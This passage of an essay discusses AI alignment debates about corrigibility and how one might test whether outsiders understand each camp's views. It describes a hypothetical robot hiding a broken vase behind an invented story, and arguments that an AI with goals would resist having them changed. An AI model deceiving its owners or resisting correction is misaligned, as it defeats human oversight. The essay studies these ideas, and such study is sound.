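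Bensinger also risked misrepresenting other people's views in his post. He reported Yudkowsky's impression that Anthropic and DeepMind had no alignment plan at all, and admitted that nobody had shown those companies a draft. Soares guessed instead that people inside each company had plans but did not agree on one.

### Explaining an intuition to people who don't share it

Christiano thought a list of safeguards was the wrong way to think about corrigibility, so he tried to explain his own intuition instead of writing one for Yudkowsky. Suppose a robot breaks a valuable vase while cleaning someone's house. It can tell the owner, clean up silently, make a weak attempt to hide the damage, or buy an identical vase and invent an elaborate story. The owner would rate each of the first three options lower than the one before, but would rate the fourth highest because they would never find out.

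Two very different kinds of behaviour therefore get good ratings, and the behaviour in between gets bad ones. Christiano called the distinction "crisp", meaning that it doesn't depend on exactly where anyone draws the line. He thought this might make it relatively easy to teach a system to tell the two kinds apart, but admitted that he couldn't yet turn the intuition into a reliable method.

One reader said this conveyed why corrigibility might be natural better than anything else they had read. Another thought Christiano was proposing that designers find every such gap and put barriers there, and Christiano replied, "This isn't how I'm thinking about it." A third wondered whether the two kinds of behaviour would still be separate in the real world, where an AI has many more options than the four in the example, and suggested asking people who consider corrigibility unnatural.

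Christiano also told pessimists that to change an optimist's mind, they would have to show that the apparent difference in kind between the honest robot and the one with the elaborate story was an illusion. Pessimists often argue that an AI has too many ways to manipulate people for any definition to cover them all. He thought this argument made no progress because it didn't address that difference. A skeptic or empiricist writing as a pessimist could use his remark to decide which arguments to avoid.

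Pessimists have tried to explain the opposite intuition, that an AI will naturally resist correction. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes a pill that would make someone enjoy committing murder. Most people would refuse it, even though they would feel no guilt afterwards, because they care about the murders, not just the guilt. The essay argues that an AI with goals would, for the same reason, refuse to let people change them. The example works well because readers already have the reaction it describes, but a skeptic can share that reaction and still doubt that training will produce an AI with such firm goals.

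Scott Alexander has written several explanations of this kind. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, he says he struggled for a very long time to understand MIRI's objection to the approach of CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI hopes to build AI that defers to people because it is uncertain what they want. Alexander summarised the objection as a joke about an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips and is willing to learn humanity's favourite colour for them, but never asks whether people want paperclips. Alexander was sympathetic to MIRI and practised at explaining difficult ideas, so his long struggle suggests that goodwill and careful reading aren't always enough to make a camp's argument easy to understand.

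Alexander's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* began by answering an accusation that people worried about AI had decided only after the fact that it was bad for an AI to resist changes to its values. Alexander cited a 2015 reference article on corrigibility and gave a link to 77 more articles making roughly the same point. He then conceded that this was "more of a point-winning exercise" than something that would convince anybody, and set out to make the worry seem obvious. Dated documents can show what a camp used to say, but a critic who accepts the correction may understand the camp's reasons no better than before.

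### Why it is hard to hide the authors

None of these attempts had members of a camp judge the entries without knowing who had written them. LessWrong's page on ideological Turing tests lists twelve posts, and none of the titles suggests a blinded, scored contest between alignment camps. This is weak evidence that nobody has held one, because an organiser might have published the results elsewhere or under another name.

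Editing the prose in an ideological Turing test would not be enough to hide who wrote each essay, because judges could also recognise the examples. A pessimist who saw a broken vase in an anonymous essay might well think of Christiano, and one who saw identical strawberries would think of Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's list of safeguards calls the AI "the Thing" and belongs to a long story that many forum members were following. An editor could remove such clues, but a camp's choice of examples is part of how it thinks. If the editor replaced all the examples with neutral ones, judges would learn less about whether an outsider could think of a good example.

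There may also be too few judges. A reliable test might need about 40, and it could be hard to find that many committed pessimists who know their camp's arguments well and have never argued with the contestants. Asking the same few people to judge many entries would help somewhat, but the result would then depend heavily on their individual tastes. Kwa and Christiano thought judges' tastes decided the comparison of safeguards.

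An organiser could partly avoid this by splitting each critique into separate points, since a single sentence reveals little of its author's style. The British researchers who studied Brexit and veganism similarly had people rate one reason at a time. Several pessimists and several outsiders could spend an hour criticising the same unpublished safety scheme, and other pessimists could then mark each criticism as sound or unsound without knowing who had made it. The organiser would also need entries from people who had only memorised the camp's vocabulary, to see how often those passed. This would test whether outsiders can produce criticisms that the camp endorses, but not whether they could keep up the camp's way of thinking through a long conversation, because the judges would see only one point at a time.
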